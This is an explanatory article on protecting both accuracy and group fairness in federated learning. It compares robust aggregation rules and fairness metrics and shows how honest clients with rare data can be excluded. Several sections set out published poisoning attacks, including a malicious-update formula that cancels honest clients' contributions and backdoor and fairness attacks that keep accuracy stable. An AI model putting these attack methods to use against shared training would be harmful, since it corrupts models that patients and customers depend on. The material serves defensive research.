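# Protecting both group fairness and accuracy in federated learning under attack

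## Federated learning, group fairness and the two kinds of attack

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. The parties, known as clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own records and sends only the result to a coordinating server, which combines the results into a global model. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016. The uses listed in *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) include next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and a drug-discovery project among more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

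Federated learning keeps clients' data private, so the server cannot check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client, whether a fake account or a real device under an attacker's control, can send back anything. An accuracy attack is meant to make the global model wrong more often. A fairness attack is meant to make the model treat demographic groups unequally, often while its accuracy stays high. The standard defences target accuracy attacks. It is much less clear whether a defence can protect both accuracy and fairness, and with what trade-offs.

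### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that most later work builds on. The server sends the current global model, a long list of numbers $w$, to a random selection of clients. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, adjusts those numbers in small steps that reduce the model's error on its own data, and arrives at a local model $w_k$. It sends back $w_k$ or, equivalently, its update $g_k = w_k - w$. The server then averages what it receives, giving each client a weight proportional to its data:

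$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k = w + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins. The formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule, and this one is FedAvg, short for federated averaging.

A hospital with 9,000 records thus has nine times the weight of a clinic with 1,000. This weighting can reduce fairness even without an attacker. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that if the large clients' data do not reflect the population, the average under-represents the groups those clients lack. Such mismatches are normal. One person's phone is a poor sample of everybody's typing, and one hospital may specialise in a disease that another rarely treats. Data that differ between clients in this way are called heterogeneous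 or "non-IID".

FedAvg offers no protection against a malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted average to any value it chooses, provided it knows what the others will send. The client subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the result it wants and divides the remainder by its own weight. For example, if ten clients have equal weight and nine propose raising a parameter by 1, the tenth can make the server lower it by 1 by sending −19, since (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

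### Aggregation rules that limit malicious updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is harder for a minority of malicious clients to manipulate. Four such rules are common in the literature.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed **Krum**, which adopts one client's update and discards the others. With $n$ clients, at most $f$ of them malicious, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to it, then picks the update with the lowest score. The sum includes only near neighbours because attackers could collude to exploit a score over all updates. Some could send remote values that pull the average of all updates toward them, and one more could submit exactly that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so ten clients may include three malicious ones but not four.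 It also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

With **the median**, the server takes the middle value of the clients' proposals for each parameter separately. In the example above, nine clients send 1 and one sends −19, so the median is 1 and the attack fails.

**The trimmed mean** also handles each parameter separately. The server removes a fixed number of the largest and smallest proposed values and averages the rest. It must remove at least as many from each end as there are malicious clients, so the rule tolerates any malicious share below half.

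**FLTrust**, from Cao and colleagues, gives the server some evidence of its own. The server collects a small trusted dataset, here called reference data, and trains on it each round to obtain its own update $g_0$. Every client's update then receives a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and $g_0$, or zero if the two point in opposing directions. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$, so that no client can win by shouting, and averages them in proportion to trust:

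$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i, \qquad T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

All four rules compare individual updates, so they would not work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the total.

Robustness has a price even when the rule is the best possible one. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, who analysed the median and the trimmed mean, considered $m$ clients with $s$ examples each and a malicious share $\alpha$. For a standard class of learning problems, no rule can push the error below the order of

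$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sm}}$$

The term $1/\sqrt{sm}$ is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as more clients join. If the malicious share stays fixed, recruiting more clients does not reduce the damage captured by the term $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$. The result assumes that all honest data come from one distribution, the assumption that federated learning most often breaks.

The crude −19 above is easy to spot, but attackers can also send malicious updates that don't stand out. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack named "Little Is Enough", which measures how much honest updates vary and adds a small distortion that damages the model without triggering the defence. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the updates that, once aggregated, push the global model furthest against the direction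 honest updates would move it. When Cao and colleagues ran such an attack on Krum in a digit-recognition task, the error rate rose from 10% to 90%. They then built one against FLTrust, but the error rate stayed at 4%, the same as FedAvg's without any attack, even with 60% of the clients malicious and colluding. FLTrust needed fewer than 100 reference examples, but these must not differ too much from the clients' data.

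These results concern accuracy. None of the four rules contains a term for demographic groups, so a server that applies them cannot detect whether the model has become worse for women or for Black patients.

### Measuring group fairness

Group fairness requires a model to treat demographic groups alike on a stated measure. A sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups. The measure must be stated because a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a model approves or rejects applicants from groups A and B, where $\hat Y = 1$ means an applicant is approved and $Y = 1$ means an applicant is qualified.

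The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups' approval rates:

$$\big|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid B)\big|$$

It does not consider who is qualified. Salazar and colleagues note that critics object to this disregard for merit, but that it is appropriate when the goal is equal representation or correcting a systemic bias.

The *equal opportunity gap* makes the same comparison among qualified applicants only:

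$$\big|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A, Y = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid B, Y = 1)\big|$$

The *equalized odds gap* is the larger of the equal opportunity gap and the difference between the rates at which the model wrongly approves unqualified members of each group. Both ideas go back to Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). With more than two groups, researchers usually report the largest gap between any pair.

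Papers use the abbreviation "EOD" for two different metrics. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the equal opportunity difference, and *GuardFed* (2025) uses "AEOD" for the absolute value of that difference. *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025) and *FairFML* (2024) use "EOD" for the equalized odds gap. A model can score zero on one metric and badly on the other, as the example below shows, so the full names are safer.

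In federated learning, the server can't compute a fairness gap directly because it has neither the labels nor the sensitive attributes in the clients' data. Salazar and colleagues list two ways around this. Clients can measure the model on their own data and report group statistics, as they do in the reweighting method FairFed, or the server can hold its own validation set. The first option is vulnerable to dishonest clients, who can report false statistics. The second requires a validation set with enough people from the smallest group to measure how the model treats them.

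Group fairness is also distinct from client-level fairness, which means similar performance for every client. Clients do not correspond to groups, since a single hospital usually treats patients from every group. Huang and colleagues use "fairness" in a sense closer to client-level fairness.

### How a large harm hides in a small group

For example, a model might screen 1,000 loan applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group is qualified. The model approves 80% of A's qualified applicants but only 50% of B's, and it rejects 90% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. That makes 320 + 50 correct approvals and 360 + 90 correct rejections, or 820 correct decisions. Accuracy is 82%, and the equal opportunity gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

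Now an attacker cuts the approval rate for B's qualified applicants from 50% to 20% and changes nothing else. Thirty more qualified people are denied loans. The gap doubles to 0.60, but accuracy falls only from 82% to 79%.

The reason is plain once accuracy is written out as a weighted sum, as Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, write it. Each group's rate of correct decisions counts in proportion to that group's share of the population. Let $p$ be the share of all applicants who are both qualified and in group B. If the attacker lowers their approval rate by $d$, then

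$$\text{gap widens by } d, \qquad \text{accuracy falls by } p \cdot d$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.3, which gives the three points. If group B had 20 people instead of 200, $p$ would be 0.01, and the same doubling of the gap would lower accuracy by only 0.3 of a percentage point. The smaller the group, the less harm to it affects overall accuracy. An attacker could even offset the drop entirely by raising the approval rate for A's qualified applicants from 80% to 87.5%. This would win back the thirty correct decisions and return accuracy to 82%, with a gap of 0.675, so a defender who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. Malicious clients may not be able to achieve this through updates alone, though published attacks come close.

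Monitoring the gap alone is no better. A model that rejects everyone treats both groups identically, so its gap is zero on all three measures, but its accuracy is only 50% because it is right only about the 500 unqualified applicants. Robustness alone is also not enough. Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero, whatever the clients send, is immune to attack but learns nothing.

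The table compares these models with two others. One loosens the standard for group B, approving 80% of its qualified applicants and 40% of its unqualified ones. The other does not change the approval rates for B but approves only 50% of A's qualified applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
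| After the attack on B | 79% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Looser standard for B | 82% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Stricter standard for A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everyone | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The looser standard for B closes the equal opportunity gap without changing accuracy, but the equalized odds gap stays at 0.30 because the model now wrongly approves far more people in B than in A. Papers use "EOD" for either gap, so this model's EOD could be reported as 0 or 0.30.

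### The levelling-down objection

The stricter standard for group A scores perfectly on every fairness measure in the table, but it helps nobody. It denies loans to 120 qualified people in group A who would otherwise get them, and gives group B no additional loans. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The term comes from an old objection in moral philosophy to the view that equality is good in itself, regardless of its effect on people's welfare.

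Their main illustration is an imaginary system that screens patients for lung cancer risk and misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk. This causes more false alarms, but a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan, whereas a missed cancer may be fatal. At some point, catching more cancers among Black patients this way would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The two groups are still unequal, but the designers can close the remaining gap by relabeling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more cancers untreated without helping any Black patient.

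Fairness methods can make results worse for the better-off group without anyone intending it. They usually look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups is small enough, and changing the decisions the model was least sure of loses the least accuracy. Both groups have such decisions, so the search narrows the gap by improving results for the worse-off group and worsening them for the better-off one. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in the tutorial examples of two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They acknowledge that the pattern alone does not prove the losses were avoidable. It is hard to tell from the usual reports, which give only the difference between the two groups' rates and don't show who lost and who gained.

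Someone who values equality above all else could accept levelling down, but most egalitarians also care about welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that levelling down is often justifiable in the settings where people now use these systems. They consider gap measures useful for diagnosing disparities, but would choose models using minimum rates instead, such as a minimum share of cancers that the system must detect in every group.

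The objection applies to defences against attack. A defence can shrink the gap between groups either by restoring results for the group that the attacker harmed or by making results worse for the other group. Readers can tell which happened only if the paper reports each group's rate separately, in addition to accuracy and the gap.

### The trade-off without an attacker

Making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy even when every client is honest, and it would be a mistake to attribute that loss to the attack or the defence. The Pareto front helps separate this loss from the losses they cause. A model lies on the front if no other available model beats it on accuracy or on the fairness gap without doing worse on the other.

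The front for the loan example can be worked out by hand. Suppose the best the data allow for group B is the original standard (approve 50% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified), the looser one (80% and 40%), or a random mixture of them, and that A's original standard is the best for A. An even mixture approves 65% of B's qualified applicants and 25% of its unqualified ones. B still gets 140 correct decisions out of 200, so overall accuracy stays at 82% while the equalized odds gap halves from 0.30 to 0.15. To go below 0.15, the model has to treat group A worse, and each further reduction of 0.01 lowers accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point. At a gap of zero, accuracy is 70%, the figure for the stricter standard in the table. This steep part of the front is pure levelling down, because B's count of correct decisions does not rise at all as accuracy for A falls.

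Duan and colleagues solve the general problem, for any number of clients and of possible outcomes. Their unknowns are the rates at which the model classifies correctly, one for each combination of outcome, group and client. Accuracy is a weighted sum of these rates, and a fairness requirement is a limit $\epsilon$ on the difference between two of them. The rates that the data permit form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable models is also achievable. Finding the most accurate model within the limits is then a convex program, an optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also a global one. Its solution gives the smallest loss of accuracy needed to meet a chosen $\epsilon$. Convexity also implies that the first reductions in the gap lose the least accuracy and the last lose the most, as in the loan example.

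They set one limit for the whole population and another for each client, since a network of hospitals can be fair overall while one hospital in it is not. Computing the exact set of achievable rates becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows, so their algorithm uses a simpler shape instead. It adjusts a model that has already been trained with FedAvg. In their experiments, it was about as fair as earlier methods and lost less accuracy. The theoretical minimum loss of accuracy assumes perfect knowledge of each person's probabilities, so a real system will probably lose somewhat more.

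Other papers trace the front by experiment. *FedFACT* (2025) plots curves for four datasets by tightening the fairness limit step by step. The method in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) learns a front for each client and one for all clients together, because clients with different data face different trade-offs.

Ordinary training often stops well short of the Pareto front. *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control* (2026), a study of clinical data, varies the weight that training gives to a minority and records the loss, a measure of error, for the minority and the majority. It measures a trade-off between two losses rather than a demographic gap, but the pattern is still relevant. Under FedAvg, the majority's loss was 0.985 and the minority's was 0.857. With a minority weight of 2, the majority's loss was 0.981 and the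 minority's fell to 0.340. Both losses were lower, so FedAvg was not on the Pareto front. The majority did worse than under FedAvg only at weights above 10, where its loss rose past 1.6.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, find something similar for demographic gaps. In their method, EquFL, the server builds a synthetic dataset from the global models of early rounds. In later rounds, it adds a correction to the clients' combined update to narrow the gap on that dataset. They tested EquFL on US census income data divided among 51 clients, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.0611 to 0.0335. When they targeted demographic parity instead, that gap fell from 0.0934 to 0.0266. They report little loss of accuracy, though improving one fairness measure sometimes worsened another.

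They prove that EquFL reaches the same optimum as FedAvg, but this gives little support to their conclusion that fairness does not compromise accuracy. The proof assumes a loss with only one optimum and lets the weight of the correction shrink toward zero during training, so the final model is the same as FedAvg's, with the same fairness gap. The measured improvements are real, but the theorem does not explain them, because the weight stays at 1 in the experiments.

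Yu and colleagues also tested EquFL with robust aggregation, using only honest clients. With the median in place of FedAvg, the correction lowered the equalized odds gap from 0.0613 to 0.0374, so a fairness correction and a robust rule can at least be used together.

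## Robust aggregation that rejects honest clients with rare data

Krum and the trimmed mean protect the global model by ignoring updates that lie far from the others. Malicious updates often do, but updates from honest clients with unusual data can too. If only one clinic in a network treats patients from a particular ethnic group, the server may mistake its update for an attack and ignore it, so the model learns nothing from those patients.

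Rance and Svoboda (2025) argue in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* that a server using a robust rule may make the model unfair by discarding rare data, while a server without one leaves the model open to fairness attacks. They conclude that nobody who trains with untrusted clients can be confident that the model is fair. In their example, drug companies train a shared model to predict how pairs of molecules interact. One company could sabotage the predictions for its competitors' drugs, and a defence that stops it might also discard genuine data on rare interactions.

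They call a model fair if it is equally accurate for different subpopulations, which differs from closing any of the gaps defined earlier. In the loan example, the original model classifies 85% of group A and 70% of group B correctly, a disparity of 15 points. The looser standard for B closes the equal opportunity gap, but the accuracy disparity stays at 15 points because B loses as many correct rejections as it gains correct approvals.

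### An honest client that looks malicious

A robust rule can cause unfairness even when nobody attacks. Rance and Svoboda show this with a task small enough to check by hand, the OR function. The model receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if at least one of them is 1. There are six clients, all honest. Half of every client's examples are [0, 0], for which the answer is 0. The other half are [0, 1] for five of the clients and [1, 0] for the sixth, and the answer to both is 1. (The paper's text and the caption of its figure assign these inputs differently, and only the caption's version fits the rest of the argument.)

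Copying the second input is a simpler rule than OR, and it fits the five clients' data. In those data the first input is always 0, so only the sixth client's data show the model what to output when the first input is 1.

Suppose the sixth client's update raises a parameter by 0.6 while the other five leave it unchanged. FedAvg raises it by 0.1, and over many rounds these small steps add up until the model has learned the missing case. The trimmed mean discards the 0.6 as the highest value, so the parameter does not change in this round or any later one. Krum selects an update from one of the five similar clients, because each of them has four close neighbours and the sixth has none.

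With FedAvg, the model reached 100% accuracy on every client's data. With either robust rule, accuracy stayed at 100% for the five clients but fell to 50% for the sixth, because the model always got [1, 0] wrong. Overall accuracy was still 92%, because only one example in twelve is [1, 0].

Rance and Svoboda argue that a server must allow for some attackers because it never knows how many there are. The server therefore removed a client here even though there was no attacker. Adding a fairness method that gives more weight to clients with unusual data would not repair the damage, because the robust rule has already discarded the client's update.

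### How much the attack and the defences change

The other half of the dilemma requires a realistic fairness attack. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single client can force a weighted average to any value if it knows what the other clients will send. Rance and Svoboda's attacker doesn't have this knowledge, so it predicts what the others will send.

The attacker first trains the current global model further on only the data that it wants the model to handle well. This gives a target model $x$. It then trains a second model $w$ in the ordinary way, on representative data, as a guess at what the honest clients will send on average. If the attacker has $n_0$ of the $n$ training examples, it sends

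$$c_0 = \frac{n}{n_0}\,x - \frac{n-n_0}{n_0}\,w$$

With three clients of equal size, this is $3x - 2w$. The server adds to it two honest models, each close to $w$, and divides by three. The $w$ terms nearly cancel, so the new global model is approximately $x$.

An earlier attack, model replacement, assumed that training had almost finished, so honest clients would send back the global model nearly unchanged. That assumption fails here because honest clients' updates keep counteracting the unfairness. Rance and Svoboda prove that the honest average becomes easier to predict as clients train on more data, provided the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Neural network losses do not have this shape. Rance and Svoboda argue, but do not prove, that the two cases are similar close to the starting model, which the attacker knows. Differences between clients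 also make the prediction less accurate. When Rance and Svoboda spread image classes more and more unevenly across clients, the attack weakened but still worked.

The attack requires very little control over the network. *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning* (Rance and Svoboda, 2023) describes an earlier version that used one malicious client among 30 and began after 80 rounds of honest training. The final model was 87% accurate on the two image classes the attacker favoured. Its accuracy on the other eight was 0.1%, compared with 86% without an attack.

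The 2025 experiments cover predicting income from US census records, classifying small images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and predicting the next word in Reddit comments. One client attacked in every round, trying to lower accuracy on women's records, eight of the ten image classes, and words that follow "I". Besides Krum and the trimmed mean, Rance and Svoboda tested weak differential privacy, which adds a little random noise during training to obscure any one client's influence.

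| Task | Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Rise in disparity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 84.8 | 81.6 | 53.4 |
| Census | Krum | 84.8 | 84.6 | −1.7 |
| Census | Trimmed mean | 84.8 | 84.8 | 1.8 |
| Census | Weak differential privacy | 75.7 | 76.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.7 | 17.9 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 91.6 | 63.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 92.0 | 63.1 | 6.3 |
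| CIFAR-10 | Weak differential privacy | 93.6 | 17.6 | 85.3 |
| Reddit | None | 18.1 | 4.5 | 118.9 |
| Reddit | Krum | 17.8 | 18.0 | −0.2 |
| Reddit | Trimmed mean | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.2 |
| Reddit | Weak differential privacy | 8.6 | 4.5 | 108.4 |

On Census without a defence, the disparity rose by 53 points while accuracy fell by three. Krum and the trimmed mean both kept the rise in disparity below two points. On CIFAR-10 they limited the rise to about six points, compared with 85 without a defence, but accuracy still fell from about 92% to 63%. Rance and Svoboda call both rules effective at preventing the attack. They were effective at limiting the disparity, but losing that much accuracy is a serious failure for anyone who wants to protect both fairness and accuracy. The Reddit disparities are hard to read as percentage points, since the model predicted only 18% of words correctly even without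 an attack.

The attack also worked against three aggregation rules that carry over part of the updates from earlier rounds. On Census, it raised the disparity by 39 points with FedAdaGrad and by 44 with FedAdam. With FedYogi it added only eight points, because the disparity was already 44 without an attack. Rance and Svoboda attribute that high initial disparity to settings they reused from the other experiments.

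The last column of the table compares each defence under attack with the same defence without an attack, so it leaves out any disparity that the defence causes on its own. Rance and Svoboda report this separately for Census, as the growth in disparity between common and uncommon data. The median was 0.53 for Krum, 1.95 for the trimmed mean and 51.72 for weak differential privacy. The noise added by weak differential privacy did about as much harm as the attack it was meant to stop, and it also lowered accuracy by nine points.

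On these numbers, the dilemma is weaker for the other two rules, Krum and the trimmed mean. Krum prevents a 53-point rise in disparity and adds about half a point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first compares the sexes and the second compares common and rare data. If they were, Krum would reduce the expected disparity whenever the chance of an attack was above roughly 1%, and the trimmed mean whenever it was above 4%. A more important limitation is that every client in these experiments drew its data from the same distribution. No client was unusual like the sixth client in the OR example, so these were the conditions under which a robust rule does the least harm.

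### When clients' data differ

The harm grows when a few clients hold most of the rare data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found this in *Attack of the Tails* while studying backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misclassify particular inputs. They divided photos of Southwest Airlines planes between an attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and ten of the 200 honest clients, then counted how often the defence accepted each client's update. Krum never accepted an update from any of those ten clients. Multi-Krum, a variant that keeps several updates per round, sometimes did, but far less often than it accepted other clients' updates.

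In a second experiment, one of 91 honest clients held 588 extra photos of planes from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled as planes. Krum rejected both this client and the attacker, and the resulting model could not recognise WOW planes. Wang and colleagues measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, and this ratio was lower with Krum than without a defence. Krum blocked this attacker but let through another who kept the malicious update close to the global model. An honest client with rare data has no reason to limit its update in this way.

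In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) varied how much clients' data differed and measured the effect of a defence called the robust learning rate. For each parameter, the server compares how many clients want to raise it with how many want to lower it. If the margin is too small, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. This undoes changes that only a few malicious clients support. But honest clients with different data also disagree, and the server then reverses part of their training too.

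The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten clients, first without the defence and then with it. Attack success is the share of inputs with the attacker's hidden pattern that the model misclassified as the attacker intended. The class gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest per-class accuracy.

| Clients' data | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Class gap (points) |
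|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 76 → 74 | 90 → 20 | 35.2 → 45.5 |
| Less similar | 75 → 69 | 90 → 13 | 32.0 → 63.1 |
| Least similar | 72 → 57 | 91 → 30 | 56.5 → 90.3 |

A gap of 90 points means the model recognised its worst class less than 10% of the time. The defence widened the gap at every level of similarity, though the size of the increase in the last row is uncertain because the gap without the defence varied widely between runs. The results were milder on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. At the middle level of similarity, the defence cut attack success from 70% to 4% and left the gap unchanged at about 33 points. The gap grew considerably, from 34 to 52 points, only where clients' data were least similar.

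Some robust rules do this damage even without an attacker. *BOBA* (2022) tests several of them on clients that hold different mixes of classes, and reports that models trained with Krum or the median "totally fail on some classes". The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did better because they use more of the clients' updates. The geometric median, which gives every client some weight, loses less from rare classes but is easier to attack than Multi-Krum. BOBA's own rule, designed for such data, nearly matched the accuracy of a plain average and reduced the accuracy of individual classes less than any other robust rule tested, so the losses under Krum are partly due to its design.

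Planes and items of clothing are only stand-ins for demographic groups. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found that fewer than 10% tested their fairness methods on data from the field they were meant for. They object to using a rare class to represent disadvantaged people, because real differences between clients also reflect geography, demographics and changes over time. They cite Touat and Bouchenak (2023) on defences that misclassify underrepresented clients as adversaries, and describe such errors as a common risk when clients' data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a mathematical analysis of robust aggregation rules, also warns that filtering out outliers may discard "minority perspectives" and describes the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness as fundamental.

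Still, for a server that expects to be attacked, the right comparison is with an undefended model under attack, which may be even worse for the minority. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a study aimed at banks and hospitals, makes this comparison for a rare outcome rather than a demographic group. It measures detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses cases or raises false alarms. The score was 0.722 without an attack, 0.030 under attack with FedAvg, and 0.393 under attack with a robust rule, so the rule recovered about half of the loss. When the server also added noise for privacy, the score dropped to 0.119, partly because noise scrambles the ordering of values on which the trimmed mean depends.

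### Why parameters alone cannot settle it

Rance and Svoboda argue that no detector can always tell honest clients with rare data from attackers if it judges clients only by the parameters they send. In the OR example, a better detector might accept the sixth client and still reject real attackers.

Their argument compares two situations. In the first, the task is OR, and the sixth client honestly trains on [1, 0] with the correct answer, 1. In the second, the task is to copy the second input, so the correct answer for [1, 0] is 0, but a malicious sixth client trains on it with the answer 1. The other five clients hold [0, 0] and [0, 1], whose answers are the same in both tasks. All six clients therefore send the same updates in both situations, and the server must treat the sixth client the same way in each. Accepting the client admits an attack in the second situation, while rejecting it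 excludes an honest participant in the first.

This reasoning is sound, and watching the clients for longer would not help, because the updates could match in every round. Asking the sixth client to describe its data would not help either, since a malicious client can give the same description as an honest one. But the argument only rules out a detector that is right about every client on every task, and doesn't set a minimum error rate. It also depends on the sixth client being the only one with [1, 0]. If another honest client held that input, its update would differ between the two tasks, and the server would have some evidence.

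A server that holds labelled data no longer has to judge clients by their parameters alone. A single example of [1, 0] with its correct answer is enough to tell the two situations apart, because the server can run the sixth client's model on it and check the output. Some defences use reference data for this kind of check. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), for example, proposes a score for both robustness and fairness.

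However, the labelled data must include the rare case. Examples of [0, 0] and [0, 1] alone would not help the server. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people contains nobody from it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A reference set of the size FLTrust needs could therefore easily miss the people whose clients most need protection from wrongful rejection, unless the server deliberately includes them.

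Rance and Svoboda also argue more generally that a server cannot work backwards from a model's parameters to the data behind them, because different datasets can produce the same trained model. They cite Shumailov and colleagues (2021), who produced malicious models from clean data just by changing the order of the examples. This makes it likely that honest and malicious updates sometimes overlap, but does not show how often. In Rance and Svoboda's own test with handwritten digits, models from clients that held only zeros and ones appeared close to models with a backdoor on a two-dimensional plot. The models have far more dimensions, and they acknowledge that the plot exaggerates the similarity. On CIFAR-10, Krum consistently ranked the attacker as the least trustworthy client, but it also persistently ranked some honest clients below others, even though the data had been distributed at random.

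Another way to reduce the conflict is to stop requiring one model for all clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) argue that a single model cannot fit clients whose data come from different processes, and that this mismatch severely limits robustness. In their method, each client trains its own final layer, and the server uses robust aggregation only for the layers that all clients share. Their error bound has no permanent term for differences between clients. A client with rare data would at least keep a final layer fitted to its own cases, though the server could still exclude its updates to the shared layers. Rance and Svoboda set personalised models aside because such models do not apply to the general case.

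### A filter that measures fairness directly

A server that holds suitable data can itself test clients' models for unfairness. Rance and Svoboda propose a filter that measures how each client's model affects the disparity in accuracy and treats clients that widen it significantly as malicious. They note that checking a model for every possible backdoor is computationally intractable, but checking its fairness on a list of attributes chosen beforehand is fairly easy. With this filter, the attack on CIFAR-10 raised the disparity by only 0.34 points, compared with about six for Krum and the trimmed mean. They report no accuracy for this test, so it is unclear whether the filter also avoided the 28-point loss.

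The filter can reject a client with rare data even though it evaluates clients by their effect on the disparity. Rance and Svoboda constructed an example with the XOR function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Five clients each hold equal shares of the input pairs [0, 0], [1, 0] and [1, 1]. The sixth holds equal shares of all four pairs and is the only client with [0, 1].

Without [0, 1], the task is easy because a model can subtract the second number from the first and output 1 if the result is above one half. No weighted sum with a single cut-off works for all four inputs. To learn [0, 1] as well, the network has to replace the simple rule with a more complicated one, and it may get some of the other inputs wrong in the process.

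The anonymous preprint of *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* explains that including the sixth client for a single round temporarily lowers accuracy on some of the other clients' data and makes the model less fair. The filter therefore rejects the client, although the model can only become fair by learning from it. With the filter, accuracy was 100% for the five clients and 75% for the sixth, meaning the model never learned [0, 1]. Without a defence, accuracy reached 100% for all six clients.

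Unlike in the OR example, the server here has enough information to detect that the final model is unfair. It fails because it chooses clients only by their effect on the next round. Testing each client's effect over several rounds might work better, but it could give a real attacker more time to do damage. Rance and Svoboda did not test this.

### What a wrongly excluded client loses

The most direct loss is a model that works badly on the client's own data, as in both examples. Taik and colleagues describe other losses that accuracy does not measure. If the server mistakes an honest client for an adversary because its patients or customers are unlike everyone else's, the client's reputation may suffer and it may be excluded from later projects. It also loses income if the network pays for participation.

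When the client is an institution, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Taik and colleagues note that if a hospital or bank gets a worse model because it was rated a poor contributor, the model may hurt patients or customers more than the institution. The same is true when a hospital receives the full global model but the server has ignored its updates, because its patients then depend on predictions learned from other people's data.

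Taik and colleagues ask designers to consider whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker. They note that work on robustness often acknowledges false positives and includes ways to correct them. They warn that without such correction, clients may lose trust and stop taking part. If a clinic with rare data leaves for this reason, patients like its own become even rarer in the remaining data.

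## Attacks that widen the gap between groups and leave accuracy almost unchanged

Rance and Svoboda's attack made the model unfair, but on CIFAR-10 it also cut accuracy from 93% to 18%, a drop that a server would detect using a few test images. Other fairness attacks hardly change accuracy. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* that needs only one malicious client among ten. They report that it increases bias by up to 90%, although that is one of the smaller increases in their data. Their other results show a weakness in defences that check only for outliers or lost accuracy.

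### Why accuracy can stay the same

For most prediction tasks, many models are almost equally accurate but make different mistakes. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, study the "Rashomon set", which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. They found that a model picked at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest one in it. They advise companies to search the set for fairer models, but an attacker can use the same kind of search to find less fair ones.

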